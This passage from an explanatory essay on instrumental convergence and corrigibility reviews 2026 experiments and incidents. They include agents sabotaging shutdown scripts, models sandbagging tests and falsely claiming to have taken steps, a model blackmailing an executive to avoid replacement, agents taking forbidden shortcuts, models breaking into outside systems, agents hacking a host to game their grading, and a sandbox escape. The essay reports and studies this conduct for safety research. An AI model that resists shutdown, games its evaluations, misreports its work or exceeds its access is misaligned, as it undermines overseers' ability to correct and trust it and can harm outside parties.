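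Nayebi extends the guarantee to agents that create other agents, as long as the new agents keep the same ranked goals. If someone can modify the agent in arbitrary ways, no general procedure can determine whether the modified agent will ever stop being corrigible. Developers can check its behaviour over a fixed number of steps, but they would have to repeat the check as the agent kept running and changing, and the agent would have to keep allowing the checks.

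## Do today's AI agents behave as the argument predicts?

Much of the argument was made before anyone could test it. Omohundro's chess robot was a thought experiment, and the theorems on power-seeking describe ideal agents in small, simple worlds. Language-model agents can now run programs, spend budgets and find out that someone plans to switch them off, so researchers can test whether they protect themselves or gather resources when that would help with a task.

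Sometimes they do. It's harder to say why, because the same act can have at least three causes:

| Cause | Why the model blocks its shutdown | What should change its behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental reasoning | Shutdown would stop it from finishing its task | Whether blocking the shutdown really helps |
| Imitation | AIs in stories, or people in similar situations, would do so | How the scene is written, and which texts the model learned from |
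| Confusion | It takes "finish the task" to outrank "allow the shutdown" | Clearer instructions |

The causes can combine, since a model may misread its instructions and then reason well about how to follow them. Developers can fix confusion with a better prompt and may be able to fix imitation with better training data, but instrumental reasoning would be harder to remove because it comes from the same planning ability that makes an agent useful.

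### Sabotaging a shutdown script

The best-known experiment comes from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour. A model works through some simple maths problems and learns that its machine will shut down before it has finished. It can allow the shutdown, or tamper with the shutdown mechanism and keep working. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes tampered with the mechanism.

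The wording of the prompt made a large difference. Chin (2026) reports in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* that in early trials, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow it, and in 7 of 100 runs with one.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same setting. They found that the model resisted shutdown in a misguided attempt to complete what it took to be its main goal. When they told it explicitly that complying with the shutdown came first, it stopped resisting.

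Confusion explains much of the behaviour, but probably not all of it. Chin reports that Grok 4 still interfered about 90% of the time when given an instruction of that kind. Schlatter and colleagues found that models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt (where developers put their standing instructions) than when it was in the user's message. If models were only unsure which instruction had priority, we would expect them to obey it more often in the system prompt.

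The confusion explanation is compatible with instrumental reasoning. A model that misjudges which instruction matters more, and so disables a shutdown script to reach the last maths problem, has done roughly what Omohundro's robot would do, for the same reason. But this kind of self-preservation is tied to one unfinished task, and nothing in the experiment suggests that the model would protect itself if it had nothing left to do. It is easy to correct by rewording the prompt as long as the goal comes from there, but rewording might not help if an agent had picked up a goal in training.

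### Shortcuts in ordinary office work

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) presents seven tasks that look more like ordinary work than a maths quiz interrupted by a shutdown warning. In one, an agent has to keep a cloud service running when its team is short of credits. It can scale the service down and ask for an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. In another, it has to finish some analyses before its machine is decommissioned, and it could interfere with the decommissioning.

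The researchers ran ten models on eight versions of each task, three times each, for a total of 1,680 runs. After each run, a program checked the state of the system to see whether the agent had taken the shortcut. Agents took it in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of those runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut.

The eight versions are more informative than the total, because they differ in only one or two respects. Each row covers 210 runs:

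| Version | Runs with a shortcut |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, permitted route open (the baseline) | 4 |
| Baseline, with someone watching | 6 |
| Baseline, with a vague rule about the shortcut | 14 |
| Baseline, with the task described as critical | 4 |
| Critical task, with an existential threat added | 3 |
| Shortcut allowed and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut allowed but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, permitted route blocked | 37 |

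(In 18 of the 86 cases the researchers had allowed the shortcut, so the agent broke no rule. Without those two versions the rate is 5.4%.)

Blocking the permitted route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. When the researchers allowed the shortcut, agents used it 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't. Instrumental reasoning predicts both results. The records of individual runs also support the prediction. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear evidence of a shortcut aimed at the task in 83 cases. The agent had tried the official route first in 74 of these and had opened the relevant policy before acting in 69, so it had usually had the chance to read the rule.

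Describing the task as critical made no difference, but this is weak evidence against instrumental reasoning because the permitted route was still open in those versions, and agents nearly always succeeded by using it. A more important task should justify a bigger violation, but an agent that can succeed legitimately has no reason to cheat. A better test would describe the task as critical and also block the permitted route, which none of the eight versions does.

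Models also responded differently to the same obstacle. When safe cuts still left the cloud service 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that finance would sort it out later, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, a reminder of the policy reduced shortcuts on blocked tasks from 13 of 18 runs to 4 of 18. Giving the agent an approved way to report that it was stuck worked equally well, which is encouraging because any company could do it.

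Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users. Some agents misdescribed their actions, and one called an unauthorised transfer "finance-approved", but the researchers don't treat this as proof of deliberate deception. They also caution that their results don't confirm the instrumental convergence thesis. That thesis concerns agents with many different final goals, and these agents were all doing assigned jobs.

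### Decisions about the agent itself

*SURVAIVAL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the agent's own fate, which was mostly a side issue in those tasks. It contains 142 scenarios in which a simulated person leaves an agent to make a decision about itself. In one, a hospital pharmacy agent has to report its own faulty dose checks, which will get it deactivated. In another, a research assistant learns that stopping for a security update will mean permanent deletion, and that nobody is likely to notice if it carries on. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite replied that it would keep running in the background, and it never used the shutdown tool.

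Across 15 models and 6,944 episodes, agents showed self-preservation 26.4% of the time. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70% of those cases, or about 18% of all episodes, the step the person needed never happened. Agents refused outright less often than they quietly failed to act. To someone reading only the conversation, many would have seemed to comply. In 35% of the cases the agent promised to take the step and didn't, and in another 9% it claimed to have taken a step it hadn't.

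The researchers then softened the consequence in 12 of the scenarios, so the agent faced restriction instead of permanent deletion. The share of episodes in which self-preservation blocked the outcome fell from 24% to 12%. The drop varied widely between models. It was 39 percentage points for Claude Haiku 5.5, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's share hardly changed.

The two experiments set different tasks and counted different behaviour, so the gap between the 26.4% and the 5.1% from *Instrumental Choices* doesn't show that agents got worse between May and November 2026. Zhang and colleagues set out to create pressure, and their base scenarios combined eight conditions that might encourage self-preservation. Most of the office tasks, by contrast, left an easy, honest way to succeed. *Instrumental Choices* counted only a completed shortcut, while Zhang and colleagues also counted milder behaviour, including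 protesting before complying and handing a decision back to the person who had delegated it. Handing the decision back made up 43% of Haiku 5.5's cases, and a cautious human assistant might do the same. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was in both experiments, scored 16.7% in one and 64% in the other.

The two studies even use the word "stakes" differently. For Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues it mainly means how much the task matters, and for Zhang and colleagues it means how much the agent stands to lose. The findings that higher stakes had no effect in the first study and a large effect in the second therefore don't contradict each other. Anthropic similarly warns that because researchers deliberately search for failures in its audits, the frequencies they find are only rough, and differences between models may partly reflect which model the search was aimed at.

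### Is the agent protecting itself?

Zhang and colleagues' most useful experiments kept the decision the same but varied how the outcome would affect the agent. In one, an agent took a short knowledge test. It deliberately answered wrongly 24% of the time when doing well would get it replaced and deleted, compared with 5% when nothing depended on the score. In another, an agent labelled transcripts for training a lie detector. It mislabelled deceptive transcripts in 21% of episodes when the detector would monitor the agent itself, and in 7% when the detector would monitor another agent or a human employee.

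Other pairs are evidence against self-interest as the explanation. A coding agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of episodes. When that memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes, the agent resisted in 54%. Agents also resisted a cost cut slightly more often when it threatened an ordinary software tool than when it threatened the agent (64% against 51%). Some of what researchers label self-preservation is therefore a more general reluctance to destroy something useful. That trait is much less worrying, though it could still make an agent hard to switch off.

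Agents also gave mixed reasons, citing their own fate in 37% of the cases, the task in 30% and other people in 19%. Softening the consequence reduced the share of all episodes in which agents cited their own fate from 10% to 3%, but the share in which they cited the task stayed at 12%. Stated reasons can be false, but these at least changed as one would expect if they were true.

Imitating people could produce many of the same behaviors as pursuing a goal. Models learn from what people write, and people lie to keep their jobs and hesitate to harm colleagues. Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research in which models acted to prevent other models from being shut down. The researchers suggested that the models might be reproducing human patterns or have a general aversion to harming other agents. An agent pursuing only its own task would often have no reason to protect another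 agent.

In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) tried to detect this bias without asking models about their motives. They showed each model the same test scores for an old system and a slightly better replacement, then had it answer once as the old system and once as the replacement. If the model argued for keeping the old system in the first role and for upgrading in the second, they counted it as self-preservation. Most of the 23 models did this in more than 40% of 1,000 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, 3.5%.

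That is good evidence of bias, but the name seems too strong. Playing an assigned role would explain why a model argues for whichever system it is told it is, even if it has no interest in survival. A salesperson who changes employers similarly starts praising a product they used to sell against.

Role-play doesn't fully explain this behaviour either. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier Anthropic experiment in which Claude Opus 4 could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. It did so in 55.1% of the runs where it stated the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated it was in a test. If the model were only acting out a story, it should have blackmailed the executive at least as often when it recognised the story as fiction.

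### The incidents of 2026

Experiments do not show whether agents would behave similarly outside a laboratory. In the summer of 2026, several agents did, though each was supposed to be taking a test.

In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. The models were doing security exercises in which they had to retrieve a secret piece of data from a fictional target. Their instructions said that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In all four incidents the models were pursuing the secret data that the exercise had told them to find. They differed in how they treated signs that they had reached the outside world:

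| Model | How it treated the evidence | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Kept saying that it was in a simulation, despite strong signs that it wasn't | Carried on. In reruns, only unambiguous proof stopped it |
| Internal research model | Checked, but concluded that it was in a copy of the internet | Stopped when it realised its mistake, though it carried on in most reruns |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognised a real company but assumed that it was part of the exercise | Carried on. In reruns, hints that it lacked permission made this much less likely |
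| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic hadn't yet studied this case in depth | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. By September, after further investigation, it thought Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the history of the task, were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic called this "biased reasoning" and named recklessness as the other main fault. It found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight.

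The Mythos 5 incident fits the argument's account of persistence quite well. The runs in these incidents lasted 10 to 34 hours, and the models stayed on task throughout, whereas the Hot Mess study found that models' errors become less consistent over longer runs. But in the classic argument, the agent knows it will cause harm and judges the goal worth it. Mythos 5 seems instead to have avoided drawing the conclusion that would have made it stop, which may be harder to catch. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads models' reasoning, and it missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning persuaded it that nothing real was at stake.

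The UK AI Security Institute had a separate incident with the same model in tests that deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes the Institute's researchers as saying they were unsure when the agent understood that its actions were real.

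Most of the cases Anthropic described in October were much milder. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers models that submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around limits on what they could fetch, or reached data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and the behaviour significantly less severe than in the earlier incidents. The behaviour resembles that in the office tasks, where an agent meets a restriction and finds a way past it instead of stopping to ask.

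The most prominent incident involved OpenAI. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that hundreds of the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, to find out how an evaluation was grading them. This is a clear example of agents pursuing a proxy, in this case the score that the evaluators were using to measure ability.

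Experts disagree about how much these incidents show about alignment. Kapoor and Narayanan take a position between the cybersecurity community and AI safety researchers, who have mostly seen a crisis for alignment. Anthropic accepts part of each view. It believes that its four incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated, but also that Claude should behave well when such barriers fail. Incidents this serious also seem to have been rare at Anthropic, which searched roughly 481 million transcripts, reviewed 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no other case as severe. But in most of those transcripts, the model had no chance to do anything similar.

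### Have agents acquired money or computing power?

The argument predicts that agents will gather resources as well as protect themselves. The clearest documented case is again Mythos 5, which at one point needed to pay for something to continue its exercise. It looked for cryptocurrency and tried to use payment credentials. When that failed, it found a free alternative. Nobody had asked it to obtain money. It sought a small amount for one immediate purpose and apparently stopped looking when it no longer needed any.

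Access to systems or accounts can also be a resource, and authentication tokens give a program that access. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes Anthropic as having seen "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" by Claude Opus 4.6 during internal use. Anthropic listed this alongside other over-eager behaviour, such as sending unauthorised emails to complete a task.

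Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) make a stronger claim in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*. Citing Dwarkesh Patel, they write that groups of OpenAI's agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. If accurate, this is closer to what the argument predicts than anything Mythos 5 did, because agents that cooperate can pool what they gather. But it's a second-hand summary by people who have long argued that such systems will kill everyone, and they don't specify the resources or how much the agents obtained. In the same passage, they mention agents sacrificing themselves for others. Instrumental reasoning could explain this better than a survival instinct would, since an agent that cares about a result may do best to let another agent finish the job.

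In experiments, agents seem more inclined to keep resources than to seek them. Agents resisted giving up access or computing power in 69% of episodes, the highest rate among the nine types of decision that Zhang and colleagues tested. Resistance to shutdown, which researchers have studied far more, ranked near the middle. In *Instrumental Choices*, taking another team's credits was one of the three most common shortcuts, but using a more privileged account to get GPU time was not.

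Getting what the current step requires is still different from stockpiling for unknown future needs, which is what makes the drug-discovery agent dangerous. A stockpile is useful mainly to an agent with a long-term goal, and most of these tasks would have ended within a day or two. Companies are starting to use agents for longer work, which may give the agents more reason to stockpile.

### Do more capable models behave better?

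On several measures, today's AI agents behave as the argument predicts. In the *SURVAIVAL* scenarios, Google's newer Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4%, compared with 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest rates, while the smaller Haiku 5.5 reached 61%. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In Migliarini and colleagues' test, one small OpenAI model's rate fell from 69.8% with little reasoning to 37.9% with a lot.

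There are exceptions. In the same test, GPT-5.1 scored 20.3% and GPT-5.2 scored 61.3%, and general ability didn't predict the results. Mythos 5 was among Anthropic's strongest models when it caused the worst incident, and Anthropic's checks before release hadn't indicated misbehaviour that severe. The differences seem to depend more on how companies trained each model than on its capability. That is good news because developers can influence the result, but it also means that a low rate in one model is weak evidence about the next.

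Some of the improvement may not be real. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that it's hard to tell whether companies' training has just taught models to game the alignment benchmarks. Models' ability to recognise tests makes it even harder to tell, although it didn't obviously distort the *SURVAIVAL* results. Two of the three models whose reasoning the researchers could read called almost every episode a test but still showed self-preservation.

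Harm can also rise while the rate of misbehavior falls. Suppose a model misbehaves in 80% of the situations that give it an incentive to misbehave, and its successor does so in 30%. If the successor can do five times as much damage each time, the expected damage nearly doubles.

### What can these agents tell us about superintelligence?

Researchers can test parts of the argument on today's agents. Experiments have shown that a model can, without being asked, tamper with its off-switch or take resources to finish a task, and that it does so more often when no permitted method works. Before 2024, a sceptic could reasonably have doubted that systems trained on human text would do any of this. Experiments have also shown that ordinary measures, such as giving the model clearer priorities and a way to report that it is stuck, prevent much of this behaviour.

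Today's agents can't show how an agent would behave if it could really take control, since even an agent with a mistaken goal has little reason to try when it would almost certainly fail. Defenders of the argument are right to say this, but if the incidents of 2026 make the argument more likely to be true, a year without incidents would have made it at least slightly less likely. Good behaviour from agents that had a tempting opportunity and no sign that it was a test should also count as some evidence against the argument.

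Outside reviewers have also given the weakness of present agents as their main reason for calling the current risk low. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading It For The Cybers* notes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that section for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought that "low" was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

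Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that a higher risk would have been detected. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

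Limited capability is reassuring only while it lasts. In a separate review in November, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities were also getting harder to measure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its assessment that models' capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". If they did, the low rates measured in today's agents would be a poor guide to their successors, and people relying on those rates might not find out until the successors were in use.

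## Can useful AI be built without one of these features?

The classic danger comes from an agent that pursues a goal persistently, searches hard for ways to reach it, gathers resources and improves itself. Developers who can't verify an agent's goal could leave out or weaken one of these features. This makes the AI less useful in some way, which gives someone a motive to restore the feature.

### Predicting without pursuing a goal

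The engineer Eric Drexler proposed in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI could reach superhuman ability as a large collection of separate services instead of a single agent. Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a part, and then stops. Services can also build new services, so AI research could speed up greatly without any one system rewriting itself.

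A drug company might use one service to propose molecules, another to score them on how well they are likely to work and a third to plan trials, while people decide what to pass from one to the next. None of these services would gain anything by stopping the developers from correcting a flawed score, because none has a goal that outlasts its task. But the company might still sell a drug that damages livers if nobody noticed the flaw. Using separate services makes a mistake easier to correct without making it less likely. It is also slower, because people have to make decisions that an agent would make in seconds.

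In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world instead of acting in it. One part would generate theories that could account for the data, and the other would use those theories to answer questions, weighting each theory by its probability. For example, if a theory with a 90% probability implies that a drug is safe, and a theory with a 10% probability implies a 50% chance of liver damage, the system would give a 5% chance of damage. A system that used only the most probable theory would call the drug safe.

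The main objection is that a predictor becomes an agent once somebody puts it in a loop that chooses actions. In the expected-utility formula given earlier, the predictor supplies $P(o \mid a)$, the probability of each outcome given an action. A user can define $U$ and write a short program that queries the predictor about thousands of possible actions, carries out the one with the highest expected utility, and repeats. The loop has a goal even though the predictor doesn't. If $U$ is a flawed proxy, a better predictor helps the loop exploit the flaw.

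This objection seems correct, but the loop has some advantages over an agent that learned its goal in training. People can read $U$ and change it, and the predictor has no goal that favors one $U$ over another. They can also use the same predictor to predict a plan's other effects. These advantages are smaller if the loop plans well enough to protect its own $U$.

A predictor can also influence the world through its answers. Suppose customers trust a predictor's forecasts about a bank. A forecast that the bank will survive the week is right 80% of the time, but a forecast of collapse is right 95% of the time because it leads customers to withdraw their money. A predictor rewarded for accuracy would learn to forecast collapse, even though it has no goal involving the bank. Stuart Armstrong suggested rewarding such a system only when nobody reads its answer. Its reward then doesn't depend on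 any effect the answer has, but people have to leave some answers unread.

Bengio and colleagues would also use their predictor as a guardrail for ordinary agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes serious harm, and block the action if the estimate is above a limit. The limit has to be very low for an agent that takes many actions. If it were 1 in 10,000, an agent that took 1,000 actions a day, all just under the limit, would cause serious harm about once every ten days. An agent that searches hard might also find actions whose danger the guardrail underestimates. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, language models similarly found answers that reward models overrated.

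### Choosing good actions instead of the best one

Another approach keeps the agent but limits how hard it searches. MONA does part of this by not rewarding the agent in training for planning far ahead. Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) instead limits how selective the agent can be. A quantiliser starts from a "base distribution" of ordinary actions, such as the plans a company's staff might propose. It ranks them by its utility function and picks at random from the best fraction $q$.

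If $q$ is 10%, the quantiliser takes the probability that was spread over all the plans and concentrates it on a tenth of them, so it makes any given plan at most ten times as likely. Let $B(a)$ be the probability of plan $a$ in the base distribution, $Q(a)$ its probability under the quantiliser, and $c(a)$ any cost that is never negative. Then

$$Q(a) \le \frac{B(a)}{q}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a B(a)\,c(a)$$

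The expected harm is therefore at most ten times what it would be if the agent copied the staff. This limit holds even if the designers don't know what the harm is. That is an advantage over forbidding particular plans, which works only for plans somebody thought of.

Suppose one staff plan in 100,000 would cause a disaster costing \$1 billion, but scores very well on the agent's utility function. Copying the staff has an expected cost of \$10,000 per plan, and choosing at random from the top 10% has an expected cost of at most \$100,000. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring plan could choose the disaster every time. The table assumes that scores are normally distributed with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15.

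| Plans the agent draws from | Average score | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Top 10% | 126 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Top 1% | 140 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Top one in a million | 174 | Certain |

Selecting harder to gain the last few points of score gives up most of the safety, so moderate selection looks like a good trade-off for routine work. But a quantiliser can only choose among plans that people might have produced. If one plan in a trillion would cure a cancer, an agent that draws from the top 10% has almost no chance of finding it.

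The guarantee also weakens with repetition. Over 1,000 separate choices, the chance of at least one disaster is about 1% for the staff but could be nearly 10% for the quantiliser. If an agent builds a five-step plan by quantilising each step separately, the factors multiply, and a disastrous sequence can become 100,000 times as likely. To avoid this, the agent has to choose among whole plans, which is hard when it can't foresee what will happen along the way.

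Best-of-$n$ sampling, which Gao and colleagues used, has a similar bound. Taking the best of ten answers makes any given answer at most ten times more likely than in a single sample. Developers who sample a few answers and keep the best already have some of this protection, but they lose most of it if they sample 60,000.

### Goals that an agent can finish

Designers could also give the agent a goal with a natural end, such as making exactly 100 paperclips, with no credit for extra ones. The agent would then have no reason to turn the planet into paperclips, but it would still have a reason to make sure it had succeeded. In Bostrom's example, an AI with the goal of making a single paperclip keeps checking that it has made one. If finishing the order is worth 1 and everything else is worth 0, the agent's expected utility equals its chance of finishing, so it will use any amount of resources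 to raise that chance slightly.

Accepting any plan with at least a 99% chance doesn't solve the problem. The agent then has no reason to prefer an extreme plan, but no reason to avoid one either. A better idea is to charge it for what it uses. In this invented example, the agent loses 0.01 for every \$10,000 of recorded spending:

| Plan | Chance of finishing | Recorded spending | Score after the charge |
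|---|---|---|---|
| Make the paperclips | 99% | \$10,000 | 0.980 |
| Make them and count twice | 99.5% | \$12,000 | 0.983 |
| Build a second factory | 99.9% | \$60,000 | 0.939 |
| Break into other firms' factories as a backup | 99.99% | \$10,000 | 0.990 |

A penalty for using resources deters the agent from adding a second factory. If the agent can't break into other firms' factories, it settles for double-counting. If it can, the stolen capacity never appears in its accounts, so the worst plan gets the best score. The penalty is another proxy, and it works only for resources that it measures.

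### Limits on resources and access

The developers could limit the agent's resources and access instead of changing its goal. They could give the drug-discovery agent a fixed number of computers, a budget of \$10,000, no internet access and a week to finish. It can still search for molecules and design experiments, but it can't run a company, and people have to do any work it isn't permitted to do.

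If an agent takes 200 actions a day and a person needs three minutes to approve each one, approval takes ten hours a day. Companies will therefore tend to approve whole categories of action in advance, and some of those categories will include actions nobody meant to allow. Budgets also have to cover groups of agents, since a thousand agents with \$1,000 each could pool \$1 million.

Omohundro replies that a capable agent will treat a barrier as another problem to solve on the way to its goal. This holds if the agent would gain from getting past the barrier, knows the barrier is there, and can find a way past it at an acceptable risk. A chess program doesn't know the barrier is there. An agent with an easy task may have nothing to gain from getting past it, because it can finish within its limits. In *Instrumental Choices*, agents took forbidden shortcuts much less often when a permitted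 route was open. Giving an agent a budget that comfortably covers its task, and a way to ask for more, therefore removes much of its incentive to break out, unless more resources would always serve its goal.

Whether the third condition holds depends on the barrier. Guessing a random 128-bit key at a trillion attempts a second would take more than a billion billion years, however clever the agent is. But an agent rarely needs to guess the key if it can find a flaw in the surrounding software or persuade someone to let it in. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it. Omohundro's reply therefore applies to a growing share of barriers, although physically disconnecting a machine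 still works much better than telling an agent not to use the connection.

### Slowing self-improvement

Proposals from the leading companies would slow the use of each model to develop the next, but none would give up AI-assisted research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced two such measures on 30 November 2026. According to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), the company delayed its next model's pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) describes the other measure, an experimental 14-day wait between training each model that "advances the frontier" and using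 it for research on more capable models.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled both the six-week delay and the 14-day wait. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives a median estimate that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, and thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is so small because the rest of the company's research continues. The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, postponing the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants legislation to impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which Lifland's group estimates would postpone the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All of these estimates are very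 uncertain.

A fixed wait before a new model can be used in capabilities research becomes stricter as progress speeds up. If a company trains a new frontier model every six months, a 14-day wait keeps each one out of that research for about 8% of its time as the newest model. If self-improvement shortened the interval to one month, the same wait would cover almost half of that time. This is useful because developers have the fewest chances to test and repair each model when progress is fast. Progress can still continue during the wait, since researchers can use the previous model.

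Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, and therefore an agreement with China. The group would pause AI research as soon as possible to allow time for negotiations. Amodei rejects a pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Much of this disagreement is about how long alignment will take. Two extra months would help a lot if researchers are nearly ready, but little if they need a decade.

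### OpenAI's capability limits

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. AI companies would agree on a series of limits and could move past each one only after showing that enough safeguards were in place. As Constantin notes, the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

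It does suggest a yardstick. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i\right)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and lower is better. The logarithm of perplexity is the "pretraining loss".

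Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with three objections. The most important is that loss misses what a model gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

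| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could make the measured loss worse without weakening the model. In an extreme example from Vladimir Ivanov's footnote in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve …* (2026), a model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable. The third objection, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), is that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some of its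 recent incidents.

The third objection matters most for the argument about goal errors. Pretraining mainly produces a predictor, while reinforcement learning trains a model to pursue a score over many steps. A limit on pretraining could therefore strengthen the feature that Drexler and Bengio wanted to leave out.

The limit is still useful despite these objections. Ivanov fitted a model to 19 open-weight reasoning models and estimated that capability at a fixed perplexity rises by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. If this held for the leading companies, which Ivanov isn't sure of, a cap could at most halve the pace of progress. The real effect might be smaller, because a cap would also give companies a reason to improve everything it didn't cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise thinks perplexity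 misses at least half the picture but is still highly useful to track. Kaplan would also measure finished models' capabilities, their ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research, which seems clearly better than relying on one number.

### Who would put the missing feature back?

If developers leave out goal-directedness, users can add it back. Turning a good predictor into an agent takes only a short program, and customers who pay for finished work have a reason to write it. The essayist Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will also learn better than passive systems, because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run. If he is right, a company that sells only predictors will have products that are worse than agents as well as less convenient.

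Companies can loosen a quantiliser just as easily. In the earlier table, moving from the top 10% to the top 1% raises the average score from 126 to 140 and the highest possible chance of a \$1 billion disaster from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. This adds up to \$900,000 per plan to the expected cost to the world. If the company would have to pay only \$10 million of the damage, its own expected cost rises by at most \$9,000, and it will make the change whenever a better plan earns more than that. Making companies pay for the harm they cause brings their costs closer to the world's, but no court can collect more than a company is worth, or collect anything after a permanent loss of control. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also considers liability vital but not enough.

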